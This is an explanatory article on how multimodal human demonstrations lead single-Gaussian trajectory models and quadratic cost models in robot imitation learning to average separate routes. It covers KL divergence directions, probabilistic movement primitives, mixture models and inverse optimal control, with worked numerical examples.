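# Multimodal human demonstrations and the averaging bias of single-mode trajectory and cost models

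## Why demonstrations of one task fall into separate groups

Learning from demonstration is a way to program robots and other automatic controllers by example. A person performs a task, usually many times, while sensors record it, and an algorithm uses the recordings to produce a controller that can do the task alone. This suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving, flying an aircraft or picking up objects with a robot arm.

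Algorithms that learn from demonstrations commonly rely on the assumption that everyone demonstrating a task has the same goal, as Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) point out in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. In practice, people have different goals, and people with the same goal pursue it in different ways. Their demonstrations can therefore fall into separate groups with little or nothing in between. A model that can represent only one typical behaviour may then produce a motion that lies between the groups and that nobody demonstrated.

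### Two ways to learn from a recording

A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions over time, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is what the demonstrator did in that state, such as turning the wheel by some angle. In continuous control, states and actions are real numbers, so an algorithm can always average two of them, even if the average isn't a sensible thing to do.

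The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) separates methods that reproduce how an expert solves a task from methods that infer why the expert behaves that way.

Behavioural cloning belongs to the "how" camp. It is supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the outputs to predict. It produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every state. Fitting minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. This makes the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early case in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator that logged their control movements, about 90,000 events in all.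 A decision-tree program turned the logs into rules that could fly the plane. The rules contained no representation of a goal, and such clones could fail completely in situations outside the recorded ones.

Inverse optimal control, also called inverse reinforcement learning, tries to explain why a demonstrator chose particular trajectories. It uses a cost function, c(τ), which assigns a number to each trajectory, with lower numbers being better. A trajectory's cost is usually the sum of the costs of its steps. Many authors instead use a reward function, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Ordinary optimal control looks for the lowest-cost trajectory under a known cost function, while inverse optimal control starts from demonstrated trajectories and looks for a cost function that would give them low cost.

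Stated this way, the problem has too many solutions. A cost of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, including the demonstrated ones, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour. People are also rarely exactly optimal, so the method needs a model of how demonstrators depart from the optimum, as Levine and Koltun (2012) observe in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*.

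The usual choice is the maximum entropy model, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They looked for a probability distribution over routes that matches the demonstrated ones in their average features (miles of interstate, number of left turns and so on) and expresses no preference beyond that. The solution has an exponential form. In terms of cost it reads

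p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,  where Z = ∫ exp(−c(τ′)) dτ′.

The lowest-cost trajectory is the most likely, and probability falls exponentially as cost rises, so a trajectory that costs 3 units more than another is about 20 times less likely. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−c) over every trajectory that the system's dynamics allow, as described in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016). Dividing exp(−c) by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Fitting the model means choosing the cost under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. A cost that is low everywhere does not achieve this, because it makes Z large and so leaves little probability for the demonstrations.

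Ziebart and colleagues' model gives trajectories with equal cost equal probability, so it can spread probability over several routes. In their example, three paths from A to B are equally good, and the model gives each a probability of one third. A rival model that assigns probability one action at a time gives one path a half and the other two a quarter each.

The partition function, Z, is difficult to compute. Ziebart and colleagues could compute it recursively because their road map was finite, though it had over 300,000 segments. For continuous problems, *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) calls computing Z the method's main computational challenge, and Levine and Koltun note that the exact computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Roboticists therefore approximate Z, and some approximations account for only one route.

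### What "multimodal" means

Demonstrations are called multimodal here in the statistical sense, meaning that their trajectories or actions concentrate in several well-separated regions, called modes. In much of machine learning, "multimodal" instead refers to several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) define multimodality at a single state s in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. They assume that a finite number K(s) of sets, C₁(s) to C_K(s), covers all the actions experts take in s, with each set representing one valid way to proceed. The smallest distance between any two sets, Δ(s), must be greater than zero. The demonstrations are unimodal at s if K(s) = 1 and multimodal if K(s) is 2 or more.

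A standard example is a robot arm, whose hand can often reach the same point with the elbow up or down. No continuous range of valid postures connects the two, and joint angles halfway between them may put the hand somewhere else.

The definition applies to each state separately, so a task can be multimodal at one moment and unimodal the next. A driver approaching a lorry parked in the middle of a wide road may pass on either side, but once alongside the lorry, the driver has only one sensible way to go. The definition also applies to short sequences of actions or whole trajectories, not just single actions. The choice of unit matters because two very different routes may begin with the same action.

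In a small artificial data set, for example, people steer past an obstacle that covers lateral positions from −0.5 to 0.5. The data set contains each path's lateral position y when the person draws level with the obstacle. Half of these positions cluster around −1 and half around +1. Each cluster follows a Gaussian (bell curve) with standard deviation 0.1.

The near edge of the obstacle lies five standard deviations from the centre of each cluster, and only about three paths in ten million would stray that far. The Gaussian tails never end, so the density between the clusters is not exactly zero, but any data set of realistic size will contain two groups separated by an empty stretch wide enough to hold the obstacle. A single Gaussian fitted to all the positions would peak in the middle of that stretch.

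### Where the groups come from

Datres and colleagues trace multimodal demonstrations to differing expert styles, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observation. "Style" can mean either a way of doing something or a preference for a certain outcome, and the two need different treatment, so it is more useful to ask how many cost functions underlie the data and whether the learner can see what the demonstrator saw.

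People can use different strategies for the same task because one cost can have several good solutions. Someone walking to a shop might go round a puddle on the left one day and on the right the next, though the aim is the same and neither way is better. Similarly, pilots in Bain and Sammut's simulator could hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by making regular adjustments to the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. The experimenters therefore trained a separate autopilot on each person's flights instead of pooling them.

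People may adopt different strategies without intending to. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) describes a portable kit for controlling two robot arms by hand. In one task, which includes splitting an egg, each participant brought the arms together in their own zone, although the setting and instructions were identical. A single user's zone also changed from one location to another, apparently because the height and placement of the equipment changed the person's posture. The zones may touch or overlap, so this is stronger evidence of personal habit than of modes in the strict sense.

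A separate group can consist of valid demonstrations. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) tested methods for filtering out poor demonstrations on a simulated kitchen task in which people had grasped an object from different sides. Its proposed method grouped both grasps together and separated out the faulty demonstrations. Several alternative data representations also isolated the errors, but they split the two valid grasps into separate clusters.

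Demonstrations of one task can fall into separate groups because people have different intentions, each with its own cost function. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of a driver who is heading safely to the store one day and rushing to a meeting on another. The driver weighs speed against safety differently on the same road, which amounts to having two cost functions. Similarly, in a train station, travellers buy tickets and go to their trains, while people picking somebody up wait where they can be seen. If each recording were labelled with its purpose, an engineer could solve a separate inverse problem for each purpose, but such labels are usually missing.

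The border between a strategy and an intention is less firm than these cases suggest. Chen and colleagues consider tennis players, all of whom want to win, though some rush the net after serving and others hang back and counter-punch. Their model gives every player the same task reward and then adds a second term for the preferred style:

reward of player i = shared task reward + αᵢ × style reward of player i,

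with αᵢ setting how much the style counts. Written out like this, a strategy is a difference in reward after all. What keeps it a mere strategy is their assumption that every player puts the task first, so that all the demonstrations remain nearly optimal by the shared reward. Whether that holds for a given set of recordings is an empirical matter, and often a hard one.

**The demonstrator may have perceived something the learner cannot.** *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers a hypothetical driving data set that contains only images. If a driver brakes on hearing a horn, the data show the driver braking in some scenes and continuing in others that look the same. The driver has one cost function and, once we know whether the horn sounded, one good response. The demonstrations fall into two groups only because the data omit the horn.

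Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, work through the simplest version. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and its goal lies at one end. The teacher knows which end and always walks straight there. The student can see only a few cells around itself. The teacher's first step therefore looks random to the student, and a student that imitates perfectly will go left or right with probability one half at every step until it sees an end. Walking to one end, and turning back if the goal is not there, would be far quicker. They show that, in general, the imitator's policy for a given observation equals the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that produce that observation.

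Their second example shows how much reward this can lose. In the four-door version, one door hides a reward of 2, two hide a penalty of 2, and the fourth, which opens only with a code, hides a safe reward of 1. The teacher knows which door hides the 2 and always opens it. An imitator without that knowledge picks at random among the three doors that need no code and averages −2/3, while a student that ignored the teacher and worked out the code could get 1. The imitator does badly even though it reproduces every demonstrated mode in the right proportions. Preserving the modes is enough when they are interchangeable strategies, but not when the right one depends on a fact the learner doesn't have.

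There is some evidence from real robots that supplying the missing information works. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, studied a task where the operator could see which arm to use but the robot's cameras did not show it. Policies trained on these demonstrations chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. After the operators changed their demonstrations so that the robot first looked for the object, the policies chose correctly every time. *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) instead restricted the operator to the view from the robot's own camera. All the policies tested did substantially better with these demonstrations than with those from operators who could see more. A mismatch between what the operator and the robot can see does harm beyond creating spurious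 modes, so this second result is evidence only for the general benefit of shared information.

### Noise, skill and an ambiguity

Execution noise is the scatter of individual demonstrations around a mode, like the spread of 0.1 in the obstacle data. It widens a group without creating a new one. Poor skill, which can show up as an overshoot followed by a correction, makes a demonstration worse by the demonstrator's own cost function, whereas separate modes may all be equally good.

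A learner can mistake a fact that only the expert knows for noise. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes the two using airline ticket prices. The experts who set profit margins know about and respond to seasons and special events, which the data set omits. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts do not know them when they decide. An imitator should try to infer the season from earlier prices, but should not copy the effect of the cost fluctuations.

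Strategies and intentions can be even harder to separate, because they can produce identical data. In the obstacle example, everybody might have the same cost, which is equally low in the gaps to the left and right of the obstacle and high in between. Alternatively, one person might want to pass at −1, with cost 50(y + 1)², and another at +1, with cost 50(y − 1)². The maximum entropy formula then gives each person a Gaussian distribution of positions around their target, with standard deviation 0.1. If each person supplies half the demonstrations, the pooled positions have the distribution described above.

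The shared cost can match that distribution exactly. If p(y) is the pooled density and c(y) = −log p(y), the maximum entropy model with this one cost returns p(y), including both clusters. Recording more positions of the same kind, however many, will therefore not help decide between the two interpretations.

Which reading is correct still matters when a robot has to pass the obstacle on someone's behalf. If everyone has the same cost function, the robot can use either gap. If two people have different targets, passing through the gap at −1 has a cost of 0 for the first person and 200 for the second.

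## How one Gaussian over trajectories averages distinct routes

The single Gaussian fitted to the obstacle data peaks inside the obstacle because that is the exact maximum-likelihood solution, so more data or a better optimiser would not help.

### Matching the mean and the variance

Maximum likelihood makes the recorded data as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log q(y) over them, where q is the fitted density. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, this average equals

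½ log(2πv) + [s² + (ȳ − m)²] / (2v),

where ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the data. Since m appears only in the squared term, the best choice is m = ȳ, whatever v is. What remains is smallest at v = s². The fit therefore reproduces the mean and variance of the data, and no other property of the data affects it, including whether anyone passed between the two groups. Statisticians call this moment matching. For a whole trajectory, with a position at every time step, a covariance matrix takes the place of the variance.

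Suppose that group k supplies a share πₖ of the demonstrations and has mean μₖ and covariance Vₖ. The fitted Gaussian then has

mean μ = Σₖ πₖ μₖ,

covariance V = Σₖ πₖ Vₖ + Σₖ πₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ.

The first sum in the covariance is the average spread within the groups, and the second is the spread between their centres. The fit adds the two, so the distance between two routes counts as scatter around a single route.

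In the obstacle example, the variance within each group is 0.01 and the variance between the groups is 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.01, so its standard deviation is about ten times that of either group. It puts about 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, inside the obstacle, where practically no demonstrator went. Its density is highest at the obstacle's centre, where it is exp(1/2.02), or about 1.64, times the density at the centre of either real route, so the density can't be used to warn of a collision. A robot that follows the most probable path will always hit the obstacle, and one that draws a path at random will hit it 38% of the time.

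Unequal groups hide the problem without removing it. If 80% of people pass at +1 and 20% at −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.65. The mean path clears the obstacle by 0.1, though only about one in 30,000 of the people who use that side would pass so close. The Gaussian still places about 36% of its probability inside the obstacle. The mean path runs into the obstacle unless more than 75% of the demonstrators choose the same side. An engineer who tests only the mean path on such unequal data could miss the fault.

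Behavioural cloning often has the same fault, even when it doesn't explicitly use a Gaussian. Up to constants, squared error is the −log density of a Gaussian with fixed variance, so a network trained on squared error learns to output the average demonstrated action in each state. In the obstacle example, predicting 0, which hits the obstacle, gives a mean squared error of 1.01, while predicting +1, a real route, gives 2.01, so training favours the collision. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle, and a cloned policy that steers between the two and crashes.

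Switching to absolute error only partly solves the problem. The median minimises absolute error, and in the 80/20 case it lies at about 0.97, on the majority's route. But with equal groups, every position in the gap has almost the same loss, so minimising the loss does not favour avoiding the obstacle.

### The two directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and its value depends on the order in which they appear. With p as the distribution of the demonstrations and q as the fitted model, the two versions are

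forward: KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] dy,

reverse: KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] dy.

Minimising the forward divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The divergence averages over the demonstrations, so it severely penalises q for giving almost no probability to a trajectory people took, but it does not directly penalise q for giving probability to trajectories nobody took. The best single Gaussian therefore spreads to cover every mode and the space between them.

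The reverse divergence averages over the model's output, so it penalises paths that the demonstrators would not have taken but adds little penalty when the model omits an entire route. The best single Gaussian therefore usually concentrates on one mode. Becker, Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Expected Information Maximization*, call minimising the forward divergence the moment projection and minimising the reverse divergence the information projection. The two are also commonly called mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively.

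For the obstacle data with equal groups, the two divergences rank the same pair of Gaussians in opposite orders:

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward, KL(p‖q) | Reverse, KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 (centred on the obstacle) | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| Mean +1, variance 0.01 (one real route) | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The 0.69 is log 2, the divergence that results from leaving out half of the demonstrations. When the demonstrations split 80/20, the reverse divergence is 0.22 for a Gaussian on the majority's route and 1.61 for one on the minority's. Both are local minima, so an optimiser that starts near the minority's route may stay there.

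Ke and colleagues tested this behaviour on problems small enough to compare every policy exactly. In one, an expert chooses action a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner has three possible policies: always a, always b, or a mixed policy that usually picks c but occasionally picks a or b. A learner that minimises the forward divergence chooses the mixed policy, and so mostly takes the action the expert avoided, because always choosing a or always choosing b gives zero probability to half of what the expert did and makes the divergence infinite. Minimising the reverse divergence leads the learner to stick to a or b. A three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre cell gave a similar result. Their larger simulated-robot experiments used an expert with only one mode, so the evidence on multimodal data comes from the small problems.

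Leaving out a route is acceptable when the routes are interchangeable strategies, but less acceptable when the missing group has a different intention. The reverse divergence is also harder to minimise because its formula contains the density p, and an engineer has only samples from p.

### When averaging does no harm

The average of two good demonstrations can be a good motion, but only if the robot can physically perform it and it breaks no constraint.

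A robot with linear dynamics can follow the average of its demonstrated trajectories. In a linear system the next state is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where uₜ is the control input and A and B are fixed matrices. If two trajectories obey this equation, their average does too, with the average of their control inputs. The average also satisfies the constraints if the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. If the cost function is convex as well, as quadratic costs are, the cost of the average trajectory is no higher than the average cost of the demonstrations.

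Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues note in *Using Probabilistic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2018) that a Gaussian over trajectories can directly encode optimal behaviour when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. They expect it to remain a good approximation for physical robots that do not meet these conditions exactly.

The guarantee covers the mean path but not random samples. Suppose someone removes the obstacle, leaving an open road from −1.5 to 1.5. The mean path down the middle is then safe, even though nobody demonstrated it. A robot that samples from the fitted Gaussian would still leave the road about 14% of the time, because the variance of 1.01 includes the spread between the two groups.

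The guarantee fails when the dynamics are nonlinear. If two cars leave the same point at 1 metre per second, one heading 60 degrees to the left and the other 60 degrees to the right, their average position after one second is half a metre straight ahead. Their average speed is 1 metre per second and their average heading is straight ahead. A car with that speed and heading would travel a full metre, so no car could reproduce the averaged recording.

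The arm that can reach a point with its elbow up or down has a similar problem even when it is not moving. Suppose it has two links of length 1 and its hand must be 1.41 from the shoulder. One posture turns the shoulder 45 degrees one way and bends the elbow 90 degrees the other way, and the second posture is its mirror image. Averaging the joint angles gives zero at both joints, which straightens the arm and puts the hand 2 from the shoulder, well past its target.

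An obstacle makes a hole in the feasible set, so interpolating between two safe paths can produce an unsafe one. Becker and colleagues illustrated this with a robot arm that can reach a point by going above or below an obstacle. They fitted one Gaussian to the joint angles. The maximum-likelihood fit hit the obstacle and also missed the target, while the mode-seeking fit took one of the two routes and reached the target.

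A convex feasible set is sufficient for a safe average but not necessary. In the 80/20 example, the feasible set has a hole in it, and the mean path clears the obstacle only because of the proportions in that data set.

### Movement primitives

A movement primitive is a compact, reusable description of a basic robot movement, such as a reach or a throw. Deterministic versions learn an average of the demonstrations, according to *Constrained Probabilistic Movement Primitives for Robot Trajectory Adaptation* (2021). *Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues, 2013) introduced a version that also learns how the demonstrations vary, which has become a standard way to put a Gaussian over trajectories.

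The method describes each trajectory with a short list of weights, w. A set of overlapping bump-shaped functions, called basis functions, covers the duration of the movement, and the weights set how much each one contributes. If Ψₜ contains the values of the basis functions at time t, the robot's state is

yₜ = Ψₜᵀw + noise.

Each demonstration has its own weights, modeled as draws from a Gaussian with mean μ_w and covariance V_w. The state at time t is then also Gaussian, with mean Ψₜᵀμ_w and covariance ΨₜᵀV_wΨₜ plus the noise covariance. The simplest way to fit the model is to use moment matching again, this time on weights instead of positions, by finding each demonstration's weights with least squares and then taking their mean and covariance.

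The covariance is useful because it links different moments of a movement and different joints. An engineer can require the robot to pass through a chosen point, called a via-point, and Bayes' rule adjusts the rest of the movement to suit. If the via-point is y* at time t, with tolerance V*, the new mean of the weights is

μ_w + V_wΨₜ (V* + ΨₜᵀV_wΨₜ)⁻¹ (y* − Ψₜᵀμ_w).

Paraschos and colleagues also derived a feedback controller that makes the robot reproduce the learned mean and variance at every time step. For a movement with one mode, this controls the robot more tightly where the demonstrators were more consistent. In the obstacle example, matching the learned mean and variance would also reproduce the 38% collision rate.

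Pooling different kinds of demonstration can work if they overlap. In a robot hockey experiment, Paraschos and colleagues recorded ten straight shots of varying distance and ten shots at varying angles. A single primitive trained on all twenty could vary both distance and angle. Both sets included medium-length shots towards the centre, so there was no empty region between them for the Gaussian to fill.

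Via-points can make a multimodal primitive produce a good path, but only if someone already knows which points are good. Suppose every path in the obstacle example has the form y(t) = w·φ(t), where φ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the obstacle and falls back to 0 at the end. Paths on one side have w near −1, those on the other have w near +1, and the Gaussian fitted to w has mean 0. A via-point of 1 beside the obstacle moves the mean to about 1 and produces a good path. Specifying the goal doesn't change the mean, because every path ends in the same place whatever its weight. A via-point of 0.3 produces a path through the obstacle, and the fitted density at w = 0.3 is about 1.57 times as high as on a demonstrated route.

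The covariance also takes a lot of data to estimate. Ten basis functions for each of seven joints give 70 weights, whose covariance matrix has 2,485 separate entries. Gomez-Gonzalez, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation and Robust Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, use a prior distribution over the parameters to make up for scarce data. With this prior, a robot learned from two demonstrations to prepare coffee with equipment whose position could change. When the demonstrations have to be divided among several Gaussians, there is even less data for each one.

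### Mixtures of movement primitives

The obvious repair is to use a separate Gaussian for each route:

p(w) = Σₖ πₖ N(w; μₖ, Vₖ),

where N(w; μₖ, Vₖ) is a Gaussian density and the mixture weights πₖ add up to one. Engineers usually fit such a mixture by expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which component produced each demonstration and refitting the components. With two components, the obstacle data yield one Gaussian at −1 and another at +1, each with variance 0.01.

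The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* includes an example from 2015 in which robots learned to collaborate with people using a mixture of probabilistic movement primitives. In *Probabilistic Adaptive Control for Robust Behavior Imitation*, Jankowski, Girgin and Calinon (2021) consider one Gaussian sufficient for simple tasks, such as reaching in uncluttered space, and use a mixture for harder ones.

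A mixture helps only if the robot follows one of its components, because the mean of the two-component mixture is still 0, the same as for the single Gaussian. Jankowski and colleagues therefore use a controller that finds the most probable component, given the robot's current position and velocity, and applies only that component's control action. The controller updates these probabilities during the movement, so the robot can switch to another route if something pushes it off course.

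A mixture with too few components still averages routes. If a third group of people passes at +3, beyond a second obstacle between 1.5 and 2.5, and all three groups are the same size, a two-component mixture fits best with one narrow component at −1 and a wide one centred on +2. That is the middle of the second obstacle, and about a quarter of the mixture's total probability lies inside it. Averaging can also occur with enough components. If two components start out identical, EM assigns half of every demonstration to each, and both settle on the overall mean and variance.

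The mixtures above also describe only one scene. When the obstacle moves, the routes need to move with it. A mixture density network handles this by using a neural network to predict the weights, means and variances of a Gaussian mixture from a description of the scene. Zhou, Gao and Asfour (2020), in *Movement Primitive Learning and Generalization using Mixture Density Networks*, used one to predict movement-primitive parameters and identified two ways ordinary maximum-likelihood training can go wrong.

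In mode collapse, the network gives nearly all the weight to the most common route. Each path it produces may still be good, but the robot loses an alternative. The other failure, model collapse, happens when different scenes need different components but the network uses the same one for all of them. If some goals need a path to the left of the obstacle and others a path to the right, the network then averages the two, as ordinary regression would, and the robot collides for goals near the border between them.

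To counter both problems, Zhou and colleagues added an entropy cost to the training objective:

Σₖ π̄ₖ log π̄ₖ,

where π̄ₖ is the average weight of component k over all the training scenes. This sum is lowest when all components have the same average weight, so training has a reason to keep every component in use. The drawback is that the cost pulls towards equal weights even when people had a good reason to prefer one route. Zhou and colleagues argue that an imbalance may reflect nothing more than a demonstrator's habit, which is plausible for a drawing task but needs checking elsewhere.

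They tested the method on scenes with three randomly placed obstacles, for which a person had drawn collision-free paths on a tablet. They also used a failure cost, which pushes the network's output away from paths that failed during training. With both costs, the most probable path succeeded about 82% of the time after 100 demonstrations and 85% after 300. Conventional regression methods stayed below 30% after 100 demonstrations. The failure cost requires testing whether paths succeed, so part of the improvement came from information that the demonstrations do not contain. The advantage over an ordinary mixture density network also shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

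Even a good mixture can produce inaccurate movements. When the same team had a simulated robot hit a ball to a chosen spot on a table, the most probable movement succeeded only about 15% of the time. Drawing several movements from the mixture and trying each in turn did better, but this is practical only when failed attempts have minor consequences.

von Hartz, Röfer and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning*, separate the routes before fitting any Gaussians. They divide a long task into short skills and, for each skill, group whole trajectories with a clustering algorithm that also estimates the number of groups. For each group they then compute a mean and a variance at every time step. The robot picks a group at random, in proportion to its share of the demonstrations, and follows that group's mean path.

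They tested this on four simulated tasks with several valid solutions, such as opening any of three drawers or hanging a cup on any of three spokes. With 15 demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 86%. It rose to 94% when the robot could rule out routes that were physically infeasible in the current scene. Diffusion Policy, a neural network that generates actions by gradually removing random noise, reached 46% with 100 demonstrations. The paper's headline gain of 48 percentage points is the difference between the 94% and 46% success rates.

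Part of that gap may come from the test conditions. Every method received the exact positions of the objects, and von Hartz and colleagues note that Diffusion Policy makes poor use of such input, although it works well with images. They also did not include a single-Gaussian version in the multimodal comparison, so the results do not show how much modeling the routes separately contributed.

In a task with two tap valves, the experimenters expected two modes, but the clustering found four ways of approaching the tap. One of the simpler clustering algorithms failed on the first stage of the drawer task, where the routes differ in only one direction and only during the second half of the movement.

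When new information arrives, such as the position of an obstacle, von Hartz and colleagues use the convexity condition to decide how to update the model. If the safe region is convex and the remaining probability has a single peak, they cut off the unsafe part of each Gaussian and fit a new Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as what is left. For other constraints, they change the probabilities of the routes but not the Gaussians. In tests with added obstacles or targets beyond the robot's normal reach, these updates raised the average success rate from 57% to 98%.

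### Fitting mixtures by the mode-seeking divergence

EM maximises likelihood, so any component that covers several routes will average them. *Specializing Versatile Skill Libraries using Local Mixture of Experts* (2021) attributes the poor quality of many learned skill libraries to this averaging, and notes that the libraries often contain only one movement style. Several methods instead fit the mixture by minimising the reverse KL divergence, so a component that cannot fit all the data leaves some of it out.

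Becker and colleagues get around the unknown density p by training a classifier to tell the current model's samples from the demonstrations. If a perfect classifier gives a sample probability C of having come from the model, then log[C/(1 − C)] equals log[q_old/p], where q_old is the current model. For a single component, the algorithm then looks for a new model q that minimises

(average of log[q_old/p] over samples from q) + KL(q‖q_old).

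The q_old terms cancel, so this sum equals KL(q‖p) when the ratio is exact. The second term also keeps the new model close to the old one, where the classifier is still reliable. For mixtures, the algorithm updates each component and the weights separately.

They compared this with EM on a simulated ten-link arm that had to touch a line. EM's mixtures missed the line even with many components. The mode-seeking mixtures reached it with few components, though they covered only part of its length, and they covered more as components were added. In a task with three obstacles and eight possible routes, EM produced poor paths even with eight components. The mode-seeking method's advantage was less consistent on recordings of real traffic. It gave more realistic car trajectories than EM on one data set, but on another it beat EM only after the classifier received a map of the road.

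Estimating the density ratio is a weak point. Ke and colleagues warn that the ratio can grow without limit where demonstrations are sparse, and that estimating it well may take exponentially many samples.

*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) avoids the ratio by giving every recorded data point a weight. The algorithm alternates between fitting the model to the weighted data and resetting each weight in proportion to q^(1/η), where q is the model's current density at that point and η is a setting. A very large η weights all points equally, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, while a small η concentrates the weight on points the model already fits well.

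The obstacle example shows the effect of η. If a single Gaussian has its variance fixed at 1, the groups are equal, and the small spread within each group is ignored, one round of the algorithm changes the mean from m to tanh(m/η). When η is 0.5, a mean that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, then settles at 0.96, on a real route. When η is 1 or more, the mean drifts back to 0, so the Gaussian still averages the routes.

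When the model has several components, Blessing and colleagues add a term that discourages components from covering the same data. They compared this method, using 50 components, with EM. In the table below, variety runs from 0, when the robot always uses the same solution, to 1, when it uses all solutions equally often.

| Simulated task | Success, EM | Success, Blessing and colleagues | Variety, EM | Variety, Blessing and colleagues |
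|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding six obstacles | 67.5% | 85.5% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pushing two blocks | 45.8% | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Returning a table tennis ball | 72.5% | 87.0% | not measured | not measured |

Table tennis is the closest test of a mixture over whole trajectories because the models predicted movement-primitive parameters there, rather than one action at a time as in the other two tasks. Its 5,000 demonstrations came from a computer-trained player with a 91% success rate, while those for the other tasks came from people. With only one or five components, EM averaged the routes and did poorly, but the selective weighting still produced successful movements. In block pushing, the selective weighting improved success only slightly, with some loss of variety.

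The density ratio is unnecessary if the engineer can write down a reward function. *Assisted Teleoperation in Changing Environments with a Mixture of Virtual Guides* (Ewerton, Arenz and Peters, 2020) fits a mixture of movement primitives to a reward r(w) instead of to demonstrations, and uses the mixture to guide a person steering a robot by hand. The target distribution is exp(r(w)) / Z, which has the same form as the maximum entropy model with the reward in place of the negative cost. Log Z is a constant in the reverse divergence, so it doesn't need to be computed. In a maze of walls, one reward function produced three separate routes to the goal.

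## How a single cost can account for several good routes

One cost can account for two groups of demonstrations, as in the obstacle example. Whether an algorithm can learn such a cost depends on the shapes the cost can take and on how the algorithm approximates the partition function.

### Which costs produce several modes

A quadratic cost with linear dynamics can produce only one mode. In a linear system, every state is a linear function of the starting state and the control inputs, so a cost that is quadratic in the states and controls is also quadratic in the whole sequence of controls, u. It has the form

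c(u) = c* + ½(u − u*)ᵀH(u − u*),

where u* is the cheapest sequence and c* is its cost. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which shows how sharply the cost curves in each direction. Normalising exp(−c(u)) then gives a Gaussian with mean u* and covariance H⁻¹. Fitting a quadratic cost to the obstacle data therefore averages the two routes, just as fitting a Gaussian does. The best quadratic cost is y²/2.02, and its minimum lies at the centre of the obstacle.

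A fourth-degree polynomial is enough to avoid this. The cost

c(y) = 12.5(y² − 1)²

is 0 at −1 and at +1, and 12.5 at the centre of the obstacle. Close to each minimum it behaves like 50 times the squared distance, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, as in the data. The predicted density at the centre of the obstacle is about four millionths of the density on either route.

Engineers often build a cost as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. If the only features are y and y², the algorithm has to average the two routes. Adding y⁴ lets the cost represent both.

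Nonlinear dynamics or geometry can also create several modes, even when the cost is quadratic. For the two-link arm, the squared distance between the hand and its target is quadratic in the hand's position, but as a function of the joint angles it has two minima, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down.

### How likely each route is

A basin is the region around a local minimum of the cost from which every downhill path leads to that minimum. If the basins are well separated, a quadratic approximation gives the probability of each one. Near the minimum uₖ of basin k,

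c(u) ≈ cₖ + ½(u − uₖ)ᵀHₖ(u − uₖ),

where cₖ is the cost at the minimum and Hₖ is the Hessian there. Integrating exp(−c) over this approximation gives the basin's contribution to the partition function,

Zₖ = exp(−cₖ) (2π)^(d/2) |Hₖ|^(−1/2),

where d is the number of control values in u and |Hₖ| is the determinant of Hₖ. The probability of basin k is Zₖ divided by the sum of all the contributions. For two basins,

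log(P₁/P₂) = (c₂ − c₁) + ½ log(|H₂|/|H₁|).

The first term compares the basins' depths and the second compares their widths. If the curvatures are equal and the costs differ by 1, the model predicts that 73% of demonstrators take the lower-cost route and 27% take the other. A difference of 3 gives a 95/5 split.

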